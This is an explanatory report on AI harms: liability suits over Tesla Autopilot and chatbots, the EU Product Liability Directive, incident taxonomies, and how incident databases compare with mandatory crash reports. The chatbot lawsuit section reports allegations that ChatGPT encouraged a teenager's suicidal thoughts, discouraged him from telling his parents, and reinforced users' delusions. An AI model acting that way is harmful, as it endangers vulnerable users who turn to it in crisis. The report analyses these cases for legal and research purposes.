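In the Horizon trials, the computer's records were the main evidence of guilt. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver had clearly been careless, and the jury had to decide whether the manufacturer shared the blame.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay ready to take over. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. Angulo and Benavides' family sued Tesla under product liability law, which can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product.

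A product can be defective in three ways. A single unit may depart from its design, as with the warehouse robot's loose cable. The design itself may be unreasonably dangerous, which courts often test by asking whether a practical alternative would have been safer. Or the maker may fail to warn of a danger. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to check that drivers were paying attention, and exaggerated what the system could do.

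Courts also ask whether the danger was foreseeable. A company has to allow for the ordinary carelessness of its customers, even if it could not have predicted the exact accident. Researchers have documented automation complacency for decades, so the maker of any system that needs supervision will have difficulty arguing that it could not foresee inattentive users.

Finally, the defect must have caused the injury, which usually means that the injury would not have happened without it. Tesla's main defence was that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed, and that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee testified that he had trusted the system to help if he made a mistake. If the jury believed him, the defect had contributed to the crash before the car reached the intersection, by giving him a reason to think he could look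 away.

Tesla said that it could not find a key record of the crash, but an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla's lawyer told The Washington Post in August 2025 that the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. The plaintiffs' losses came to about $129 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists Tesla's share as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate.

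The 33% reflects the jurors' judgment of how to divide the blame, for which the law gave them no formula. If the crash needed both an inattentive driver and a defective system, removing either would have prevented it, so neither physically contributed a third. On different facts, two California juries cleared Tesla in 2023 in trials over crashes that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. The 33% verdict is better evidence that a driver's obvious fault need not excuse a manufacturer than of how much Autopilot contributes to crashes.

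Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) covered Tesla's first attempt to overturn the verdict. Tesla objected, among other things, to the jury hearing Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence had "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed its appeal in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the verdict reversed or, if it stands, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's own share.

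### Chatbots, suicides and delusions

The suits over chatbots are at a much earlier stage, and most of what is publicly known about them is alleged. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the app had made him harmfully dependent on one of its characters. The company replied that its chatbot was a service whose output was speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* explains. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Conway did not find that the chatbot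 caused the boy's death, and no jury will decide whether it did, because Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

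OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its reply to the court that November, it said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms. On the day the family sued, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That acknowledgement helps the Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective more than it helps them argue that the defect caused Adam's death. Even if a safeguard failed, he might have died anyway, and nobody can observe what he would have done without the chatbot.

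Other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, and her estate alleges that the chatbot confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. His own estate brought a separate federal suit over his suicide. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that a judge allowed that suit to proceed alongside the state case in April 2026. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports a similar claim by a man with bipolar disorder, who says that the chatbot fed his mania. The illness is a competing explanation in such cases, but an injury can have several causes, so both sides will need medical experts to argue about how the illness would have progressed without the chatbot.

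By 1 December 2026, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Raines' suit is among them. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If it is a service, strict product liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless, would not apply, although the families could still try to prove negligence. American courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. In 2023, one ruling held that Facebook was more like a service, while in another case a judge refused to classify social media platforms as a whole and examined each disputed feature separately, according to The National Law Review.

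Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Such a claim may be easier to prove because it can depend on whether the company misled consumers rather than on why a particular person died. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls, and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

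Litigants also dispute whether harms were foreseeable. In a Florida suit over a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker when a user has repeatedly told the chatbot that he wants to die.

### How many users show signs of crisis

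In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

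These numbers do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal or psychotic. It has so many users that a large number would be expected to be in crisis in any week even if the chatbot had no effect. In a 2023 US government survey, for example, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. That figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, which covers a week and comes from conversations. Some people may also turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, which would make illness more common among heavy users even if the chatbot didn't cause it.

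It is also hard to measure how many users are at risk. Suppose that 5 users in 10,000 show signs of suicidal planning. Software that catches all five and wrongly flags 10 of the other 9,995 would put the share at 0.15%, and two-thirds of the people it flagged would be mistakes. OpenAI warned that, with conversations this rare, small changes in method can alter the estimates considerably. The estimates may also be too low, since some people in danger never mention it.

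Showing that the chatbot caused harm would require a comparison. Researchers could compare similar users who received different versions of the model by chance, or check whether crises rose when a new version reached one country before another. Even if they found no overall difference, the chatbot might have talked some people out of suicide and others into it. An overall result can hide such harm, as with a medical treatment that saves 40 patients and kills 10.

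OpenAI's estimates matter more for foreseeability. A company that has published a figure equivalent to a million users a week can hardly say afterwards that it didn't expect suicidal people to use its product. The estimates are less useful against OpenAI in the Raine case, because Adam Raine died six months before the company published them.

### Europe's new rules on proof

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which settles by statute much of what the parties in San Francisco are disputing. An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove when the company holds the evidence.

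A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage.

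A further presumption applies to technically complex products. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but the burden of doing so falls on it, even when the system's developer cannot fully explain how the system works. The English presumption instead put the burden on the postmasters, who had no access to the logs.

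The directive would not have helped most postmasters, however, even if it had applied in Britain at the time. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as paying money that was not owed, or discrimination, such as a hiring program ranking women too low. It is also uncertain how far the directive will cover chatbots. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so a company could argue that a harmful answer is information, while a family would reply that the defect is in the software that generated it.

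### Which harms reach court

A lawsuit needs an identifiable victim who knows what happened, a defendant who can pay, and a loss large enough to justify the cost. A death meets these conditions more often than a small wrong repeated thousands of times. Few postmasters could have afforded to sue over a few hundred pounds, and their case became possible only when hundreds of them sued together. The settlement was still poor for many of them. The Post Office paid £57.75 million in 2019, but most of it went to legal and funding costs. By autumn 2025, later government-backed schemes had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*.

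Rejected job applicants seldom learn why a program ranked them low, which makes it hard for them to sue. *Mobley v. Workday* is a rare example of a suit over hiring software.

The number of suits also depends on lawyers. The eight states that sued OpenAI on the same day share counsel, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents several of the families, had already filed a dozen suits with other firms before it filed four more that week. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July 2026 that about two dozen cases could soon become 50 or more. A rise of that size could reflect more harm, or equally publicity or families learning that they could sue. Dividing 33 suits by 800 million users would therefore give almost no information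 about how dangerous ChatGPT is.

Settlements end many cases before they produce findings. Tesla turned down an offer to settle *Benavides* for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). If Tesla had accepted, no jury would have decided whether Autopilot was defective, and much of the evidence about the missing crash data might never have become public.

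## How incidents are classified

Researchers have to sort many incidents into categories, called a taxonomy, to learn whether delivery robots fail for the same reasons as driverless cars, or which harms most often follow from hiring software. Sidhu and colleagues divide existing taxonomies into those that classify why an incident happened and those that classify what harm it did. Causes and harms need separate labels because a robot that fails to detect an obstacle may break someone's leg or a window, and a broken leg may result from a loose cable or a badly placed sensor.

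Two incidents from 2026 are useful for comparing the taxonomies. On 22 March, a food delivery robot operated by Serve Robotics drove into a glass bus shelter in Chicago and shattered it. The company said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the glass (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1567*, 2026) and that nobody had reported an injury (404 Media, *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*).

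The other incident is an allegation. In April Meta announced layoffs of about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its staff. Twenty-six of those selected sued, saying that AI-assisted systems had scored and ranked them, and that the process disproportionately picked people who had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave. They explained that many of the scores could not build up while an employee was away (Fortune, 2026). Meta denies that AI made the decisions (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1584*, 2026). A judge found "serious questions going to the merits" but refused to halt the layoffs, according to the law firm Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. He did not decide whether the allegations were true.

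### Why the failure happened

The simplest scheme for classifying causes is in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collects 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 documents. Its causal taxonomy classifies each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system caused it), intent (whether the outcome was expected) and timing (whether it arose before or after deployment). Each part also has an "other" category for unclear or mixed cases. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between human and AI is a simplification, since many risks come from the two interacting.

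This taxonomy classifies a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Suppose warehouse managers expect that filling orders faster will lead to one more broken leg, and they accept that. The injury would count as intentional even though they did not intend it in the ordinary sense. A total of "unintentional" incidents could therefore leave out harms that a company foresaw and accepted.

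Timing is also less informative for incidents than for risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker, which applies the taxonomy to the AI Incident Database, labels only 2% of incidents as pre-deployment, since systems rarely harm anyone before they are in use.

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed a more technical scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures. An annotator first records what the system was for, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from news reports. The annotator then uses expert knowledge and earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal to work out how this system was probably built. Finally, the annotator infers the technical cause, such as training data that did not resemble the conditions of use. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential" and links it to the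 passage that supports it.

In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor annotated, 51% of the labels were only "potential". The labeling can also become circular. If annotators guess that unrepresentative data caused one translation error, that guess makes the same label look more likely for the next one, even though nobody has examined either system.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, started from a different complaint. They argued that debates about the ethics of AI usually assume that the product works, when many products do not. From 283 cases, they developed ten types of failure in four groups:

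| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Inferring criminality from a person's face |
| | Practically impossible | Predicting crime from police records, which partly reflect where police patrol |
| Engineering failures | Design | Voice recognition that flagged 97% of UK English tests as suspicious, with little protection for honest students |
| | Implementation | An Idaho benefits formula built after discarding two-thirds of the records as faulty |
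| | Missing safety feature | A smoke alarm that a stray wave of the hand could switch off |
| Failures after deployment | Robustness | A search engine that presented things *not* to do during a seizure as advice |
| | Adversarial attack | Printed masks that fool face recognition |
| | Unanticipated interaction | Police searching a face database with unsuitable photographs |
| Communication failures | Overstated capabilities | "AI" bookkeeping that accountants did mostly by hand |
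| | Misrepresented capabilities | Face recognition sold to police at a lower match threshold than the seller later said they should use |

The communication group includes exaggerated claims about what a system can do, which purely technical schemes miss. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. If so, that could have contributed to the crash even if the software had worked as its engineers intended.

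An incident can involve more than one type of failure. Raji and colleagues list the Tempe crash under missing safety features, because Uber lacked adequate safeguards for when the software failed. But the software also discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions, which was a design failure. The total number of design failures therefore depends on whether each incident can have one label or several.

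### What harm it did

The AI Harm Framework, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible from intangible harm. Sidhu and colleagues explain that tangible harm requires observable injury, loss or damage. The framework also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, and sorts harms into categories such as physical health, financial loss and human-rights violations. One event can involve both tangible and intangible harm. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Dutch system that wrongly identified thousands of families as childcare-benefit cheats. The families lost money, which is tangible, and suffered unequal treatment, which is intangible.

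Slattery and colleagues also produced a domain taxonomy with seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Some of the categories describe causes, although researchers often treat the taxonomy as one of harms. It has no domain for physical injury. A robot that breaks a worker's leg and one that breaks a window would probably both go under "lack of capability or robustness", which describes the robot's failure but not the harm it caused.

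*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and grouped the harms into five types. An allocative harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, as when women miss out on interviews because of a hiring program. A representational harm is a demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group, or its omission. An image search for "engineer" that returned only men would be an example, even if no woman lost a job because of it. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups, as when a speech recogniser makes more errors with certain accents. Interpersonal harms affect relations between people, as when someone uses technology to stalk a former partner. Social system harms affect society more widely, for example by entrenching inequality.

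The category of harm depends on how people use a system. A speech recogniser that mishears an accent causes a quality-of-service harm when it plays the wrong song. If an employer uses it to score telephone interviews, the same error may deny an applicant a job, which is also an allocative harm.

### Two incidents under seven schemes

The AI Incident Database's entries for the two incidents show no taxonomy labels, so most of the labels below come from applying each scheme's definitions to the reported facts. Those in the last row come from the OECD's incident monitor, which generates labels automatically and published them in *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) and *Meta Sued for AI-Driven Layoff Discrimination Against Employees* (2026).

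| Scheme | Bus shelter crash | Meta layoffs, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI; unintentional; post-deployment | Other (people and software together); intent unclear; post-deployment |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Goal: navigation (known). Method: object detection (known). Failure: glass not detected (known), perhaps because training data had too few glass walls (potential) | Goal: ranking staff for layoffs (potential). Method: language models and activity metrics (potential). Failure: scores that stop growing during leave (potential) |
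| Failure types of Raji and colleagues | Robustness, or missing safety feature | Design, or no failure if the scores worked as Meta wanted |
| CSET AI Harm Framework | Tangible; occurred; damage to property | Tangible financial loss and intangible unequal treatment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Lack of capability or robustness | Unfair discrimination |
| Sociotechnical harms of Shelby and colleagues | No clear category | Allocative |
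| OECD monitor | Economic or property harm; affects government | Human-rights and economic harm; affects workers |

The crash is easy to classify under the CSET framework but hard to place among the five sociotechnical harms, which Shelby and colleagues drew from research largely concerned with inequality. A researcher who used only their scheme could overlook the broken shelter.

It is debatable even whether the robot incident had a human or an AI cause. The robot's sensors missed the glass, which points to the AI. But the company later changed how its robots operate near bus shelters, so its earlier operating rules may also have contributed. The company's head, Ali Kashani, said "We made a mistake and we own it", according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

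The databases also differ on who was harmed. The OECD monitor lists only government. The AI Incident Database lists transit operators, pedestrians, road users and sidewalk users, although nobody reported an injury. Someone searching for incidents that harmed pedestrians would find the crash only in the AI Incident Database.

The Meta case is hard to classify mainly because the layoffs went ahead, but whether they were discriminatory is undecided. CSET's distinction between harm that has occurred and harm that may yet occur does not resolve this, because the plaintiffs claim that discrimination has already happened. The OECD monitor's AI-generated explanation nevertheless calls the harm "realized, not just potential". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, has coding instructions that treat a harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported and exclude harms that people only feared.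 This rule is consistent, but the study's totals combine proven and unproven harms. A separate field for the strength of the evidence, like the "known" and "potential" labels of Pittaras and McGregor, would let readers distinguish them.

### Severity

A simple count gives a broken window the same weight as a death, so several schemes add severity ratings. The MIT tracker rates ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial, property and privacy harm and differential treatment. It rates each kind separately for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the available information, which makes 30 ratings per incident, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026).

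Severity ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Averages can therefore mislead. On a scale where 5 means a death and 2 a minor injury, one death and three incidents rated 1 have the same average, 2, as four minor injuries.

Vei and colleagues cite earlier work finding that curators at the AI Incident Database often rated the same incident differently because they had incomplete information. They recommend ranking harms against each other instead of assigning precise scores, and found that their own ranking of harm types stayed stable when they simulated errors in the ratings. This suggests that random disagreement has little effect on the ranking, but ranking would not correct a bias that all the raters shared, such as a tendency to underrate psychological harm.

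A single rating can also hide differences between victims. In the Meta case, the judge thought money or similar relief could make up for losing health insurance, leave or shares. But four plaintiffs held Meta-sponsored work visas and had up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the United States. The judge said this harm was likely irreparable. Sidhu and colleagues note that CSET's proposed reporting template includes whether a harm can be remedied, which would capture this difference, although this may be hard to know when someone first files a report.

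### Agreement between coders

If two people who read the same report choose different labels, a total based on one person's labels partly reflects who did the coding. Researchers measure this by having people label the same incidents independently. The raw percentage of matching labels is too generous, because coders who guessed would sometimes match too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

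Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two coders each label 80% of incidents unintentional, they would agree on 68% by chance, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.5, because 84% is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement between coders on a random sample of 150. Alpha was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for causes. Kappa, a related measure, was 0.58 for whether an incident carried a worst-case risk. This order makes sense because reports usually describe a harm, while coders often have to infer the cause and imagine the worst case. But the gap between harms and causes is small for a sample of this size. Requiring a single main cause for each incident may also have lowered agreement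 on causes, since coders who recognised the same two causes could still disagree about which mattered more.

For the widely used MIT taxonomies, Slattery and colleagues say that they have not formally tested whether independent users can apply them reliably.

### Classification by language models

Reading thousands of reports is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to classify them. The MIT tracker's labels come from such a system. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, these labels match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' labels match each other, though some are likely to be wrong.

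*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o with the human labels for risks in the MIT repository. The two labels matched on domain, out of seven, 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved risks that GPT-4o had labeled as malicious use, misinformation or system failures. For example, one risk is that an ideal system is used for a purpose its creators did not intend. The repository lists this under system failures, but GPT-4o labeled it malicious use. Rao and colleagues regard some of these mismatches as defensible because the domains overlap. The mismatches still matter for counting unintended harms, which requires separating malicious use from system failures.

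Human labels are also imperfect. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people and a language model labelled the same 300 records by how organisations responded to incidents. The model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. The model may have chosen the most typical reading of each record, but the categories may also have been too loose for people to apply consistently.

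Using several models can help identify doubtful cases. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models label 6,639 incidents independently and treated disagreement as a sign of low confidence. Most of the records were technical security notices. Only 342 were news-style summaries of harm, and the study describes its counts for these as less reliable. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct label than it appears.

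*Whose Risks Count?* guards against invented details by requiring a word-for-word quotation from the source material for every label. A label is void if its quotation does not appear there, and the coder must enter "unknown" if no passage supports a label. This rule can show that a report contains a claim but not that the claim is true. A quotation from the Meta complaint would pass even if a court later rejected the allegation.

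### One taxonomy or several

Slattery and colleagues argue for a shared taxonomy. They point out that "privacy" can mean a model leaking its training data in one document and freedom from government surveillance in another, so two totals for "privacy incidents" may cover very different incidents. Existing frameworks also cover, on average, only 8 of the 24 subdomains in the MIT taxonomy, so a company that relies on one of them could easily overlook a risk. Shelby and colleagues likewise say that inconsistent terms make it harder for the groups working on a system to communicate.

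The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues agree that this can be useful. Legal definitions of an incident need reconciling because they create obligations, but taxonomies can serve different purposes side by side. For example, an engineer needs to know that the sensors missed glass, while a city official needs to know who pays for the shelter. The taxonomy in the study of 6,639 incidents covers only security weaknesses in language models, and the study gives a biased hiring tool as an example of a real harm that falls outside it. If that were the only taxonomy in use, such harms would have no category. Shelby and colleagues warn that any classification directs attention to some problems over others.

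A fixed standard can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy of methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories would fix that but make new totals harder to compare with old ones.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a specific question rather than a universal set of categories. The analyst defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For example, an analyst might ask how many pedestrians are injured each year on streets where delivery robots operate. That total would exclude the bus shelter crash, but a count of damage to public property would include it. The drawback is that totals based on slightly different questions can't be compared directly.

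Having several taxonomies also creates a practical problem. Sidhu and colleagues report that no taxonomy hosted by the AI Incident Database covers all its entries. Language models make it easier to classify the remaining entries and to relabel old incidents when categories change, so standardising the facts in each record may matter more than standardising the labels. For example, a model can apply a new taxonomy to the bus shelter crash in seconds, but only Serve Robotics could disclose that all three sensor systems had missed the glass.

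## Incident databases and mandatory reports

A taxonomy can only include events that somebody has recorded. Few laws require companies to report AI incidents, so most records begin with a news story, and incident totals depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

### How events enter the databases

Members of the public submit articles to the AI Incident Database. Its editors decide whether each event meets the database's definition of an incident and merge articles about the same event into one numbered incident. Atherton (2026), one of the editors, reports in the review *AI Incident Roundup* that the numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026.

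The OECD's monitor relies mostly on software. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that mention AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, first from a summary and then from the articles. The OECD listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards on its *AIM* page in mid-September 2026 and about 19,533 by the start of December, an increase of more than 30 a day.

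That total is about twelve times the AI Incident Database's, partly because it includes hazards, which are events in which no harm occurred. September's hazards included a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts and a disagreement over whether AI could halve the price of Bitcoin. The software also makes mistakes when it groups articles into entries. The OECD says that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. Conversely, one September entry combined a hack by OpenAI's agents with an unrelated copyright suit.

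The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts public submissions. Its name includes algorithms and automation as well as AI, so it might cover a billing program that applies one fixed rule, which the OECD's definition may exclude. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. But "sudden" poorly describes harm that continues for years, such as that from a hiring program that marks women down.

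The MIT tracker labels 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting events itself, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A pattern that appears in both the tracker and the database therefore counts as only one piece of evidence.

### How much of the total is misuse

The AI Incident Tracker labels about half of all incidents as intentional. Its largest category is malicious actors, and according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the vast majority of incidents in that category involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. These labels have had only a small test, in which two experts and eight language models labelled the same ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). On questions of cause, including intent, every model agreed with the experts' final answers more often than the experts had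 initially agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but ten incidents are too few to show how far the true share of intentional incidents might be from half.

Researchers at Cybernews, a technology news site, found a similar figure in a separate review. Of the AI Incident Database's 346 incidents from 2025, 179 (52%) involved faked voices, video or images, according to Voice&Data.

The editors' groupings of the 148 new incidents for May to July 2026 provide another rough check. Of these, 64 concerned scams, political influence operations or sexual images, nearly all of them deliberate misuse. Only 18 concerned robots, vehicles and other systems operating in the physical world. Removing the misuse groups would not leave an accurate count of unintended harms, because the political group includes at least one error that could mislead people without anyone intending to. In that case, two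 chatbots, Gemini and Grok, wrongly identified a genuine photograph of a graveyard in Iran as a picture of an unrelated disaster.

Reports of misuse also distort the trend in total incidents. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. But reports of malicious use grew most, to eight times their 2022 level, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. The rise in the total therefore largely reflects reported fraud and does not prove that AI systems are malfunctioning more often.

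### What the editors choose to look for

At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. In the previous three months, Atherton had searched news and fact-checking sites across the Balkans for incidents that English-language coverage had missed. He explains that reports of manipulated election videos led him to look more closely at Kosovo's press, and he then worked backwards to find older cases. The batch also contains clusters of driverless-car incidents and chatbot harms that partly reflect what the editors were researching. Atherton warns against treating any of these clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

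This work makes the collection more representative but its trends harder to read. For example, an entry added in mid-2026 covers a failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in February 2023, and it raised the total for 2023. Our World in Data cautions in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that figures for past years keep changing.

Press attention also affects incident counts. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater scrutiny of AI by journalists. The OECD finds that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. Neither trend shows whether AI is becoming safer. The share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' profits.

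The recorded number of incidents is roughly the product of three quantities:

$$N = E \times r \times p$$

The number of incidents in a database is $N = E \times r \times p$, where $E$ is exposure, $r$ is the incident rate, and $p$ is the share of incidents that reach the database. To work out $r$ from $N$, one also needs to know $E$ and $p$. For example, companies might triple the number of delivery robots on the streets and halve the number of accidents each one causes, while the robots attract enough interest that journalists cover twice the share of accidents. The count would then triple, since $3 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 3$, although each robot had become twice as safe.

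### Press reports compared with mandatory reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a count based on press reports tracks actual accidents. It used driverless cars because California provides an unusually good check. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report collisions within ten days and their automated mileage every year, or face penalties.

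The study compared California's monthly collision reports with the driverless-car incidents recorded each month in the AI Incident Database. It gives the period as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74. The dates are probably wrong, because the study's percentages are consistent with 85 months and not with 74. The database recorded at most four incidents in any one month, while California received as many as 22 collision reports.

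The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in step and 0 would mean that they had no straight-line relationship. A straight-line relationship with one count therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. To check whether the press was slow, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the press two months behind, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

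They then asked whether the two sources would at least give a regulator the same general picture. Borrowing from the way health agencies describe epidemics, they defined six phases, which run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". A fixed rule assigned each month to a phase according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The press-based phase matched the phase based on mandatory reports in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would produce 9.7%, given how often each phase appeared in each series. Cohen's kappa was therefore:

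$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.062$$

That is almost no agreement beyond chance.

The comparison made some of this disagreement unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. California's reports never produced that phase, so those 46 months could not have matched. Of the other 39, only about 13 matched. The two sources also differ in scope, so their counts would have differed even if the press had covered every collision in California. The database's driverless-car incidents include events outside California, crashes of Teslas that a human was supervising, and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software.

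The Cruise dragging of October 2023 illustrates the problem more directly. After the company suspended its driverless cars, its collisions in California's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the press-based series, average risk was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of news coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but a regulator who relied on the press would not have seen that collisions had nearly stopped.

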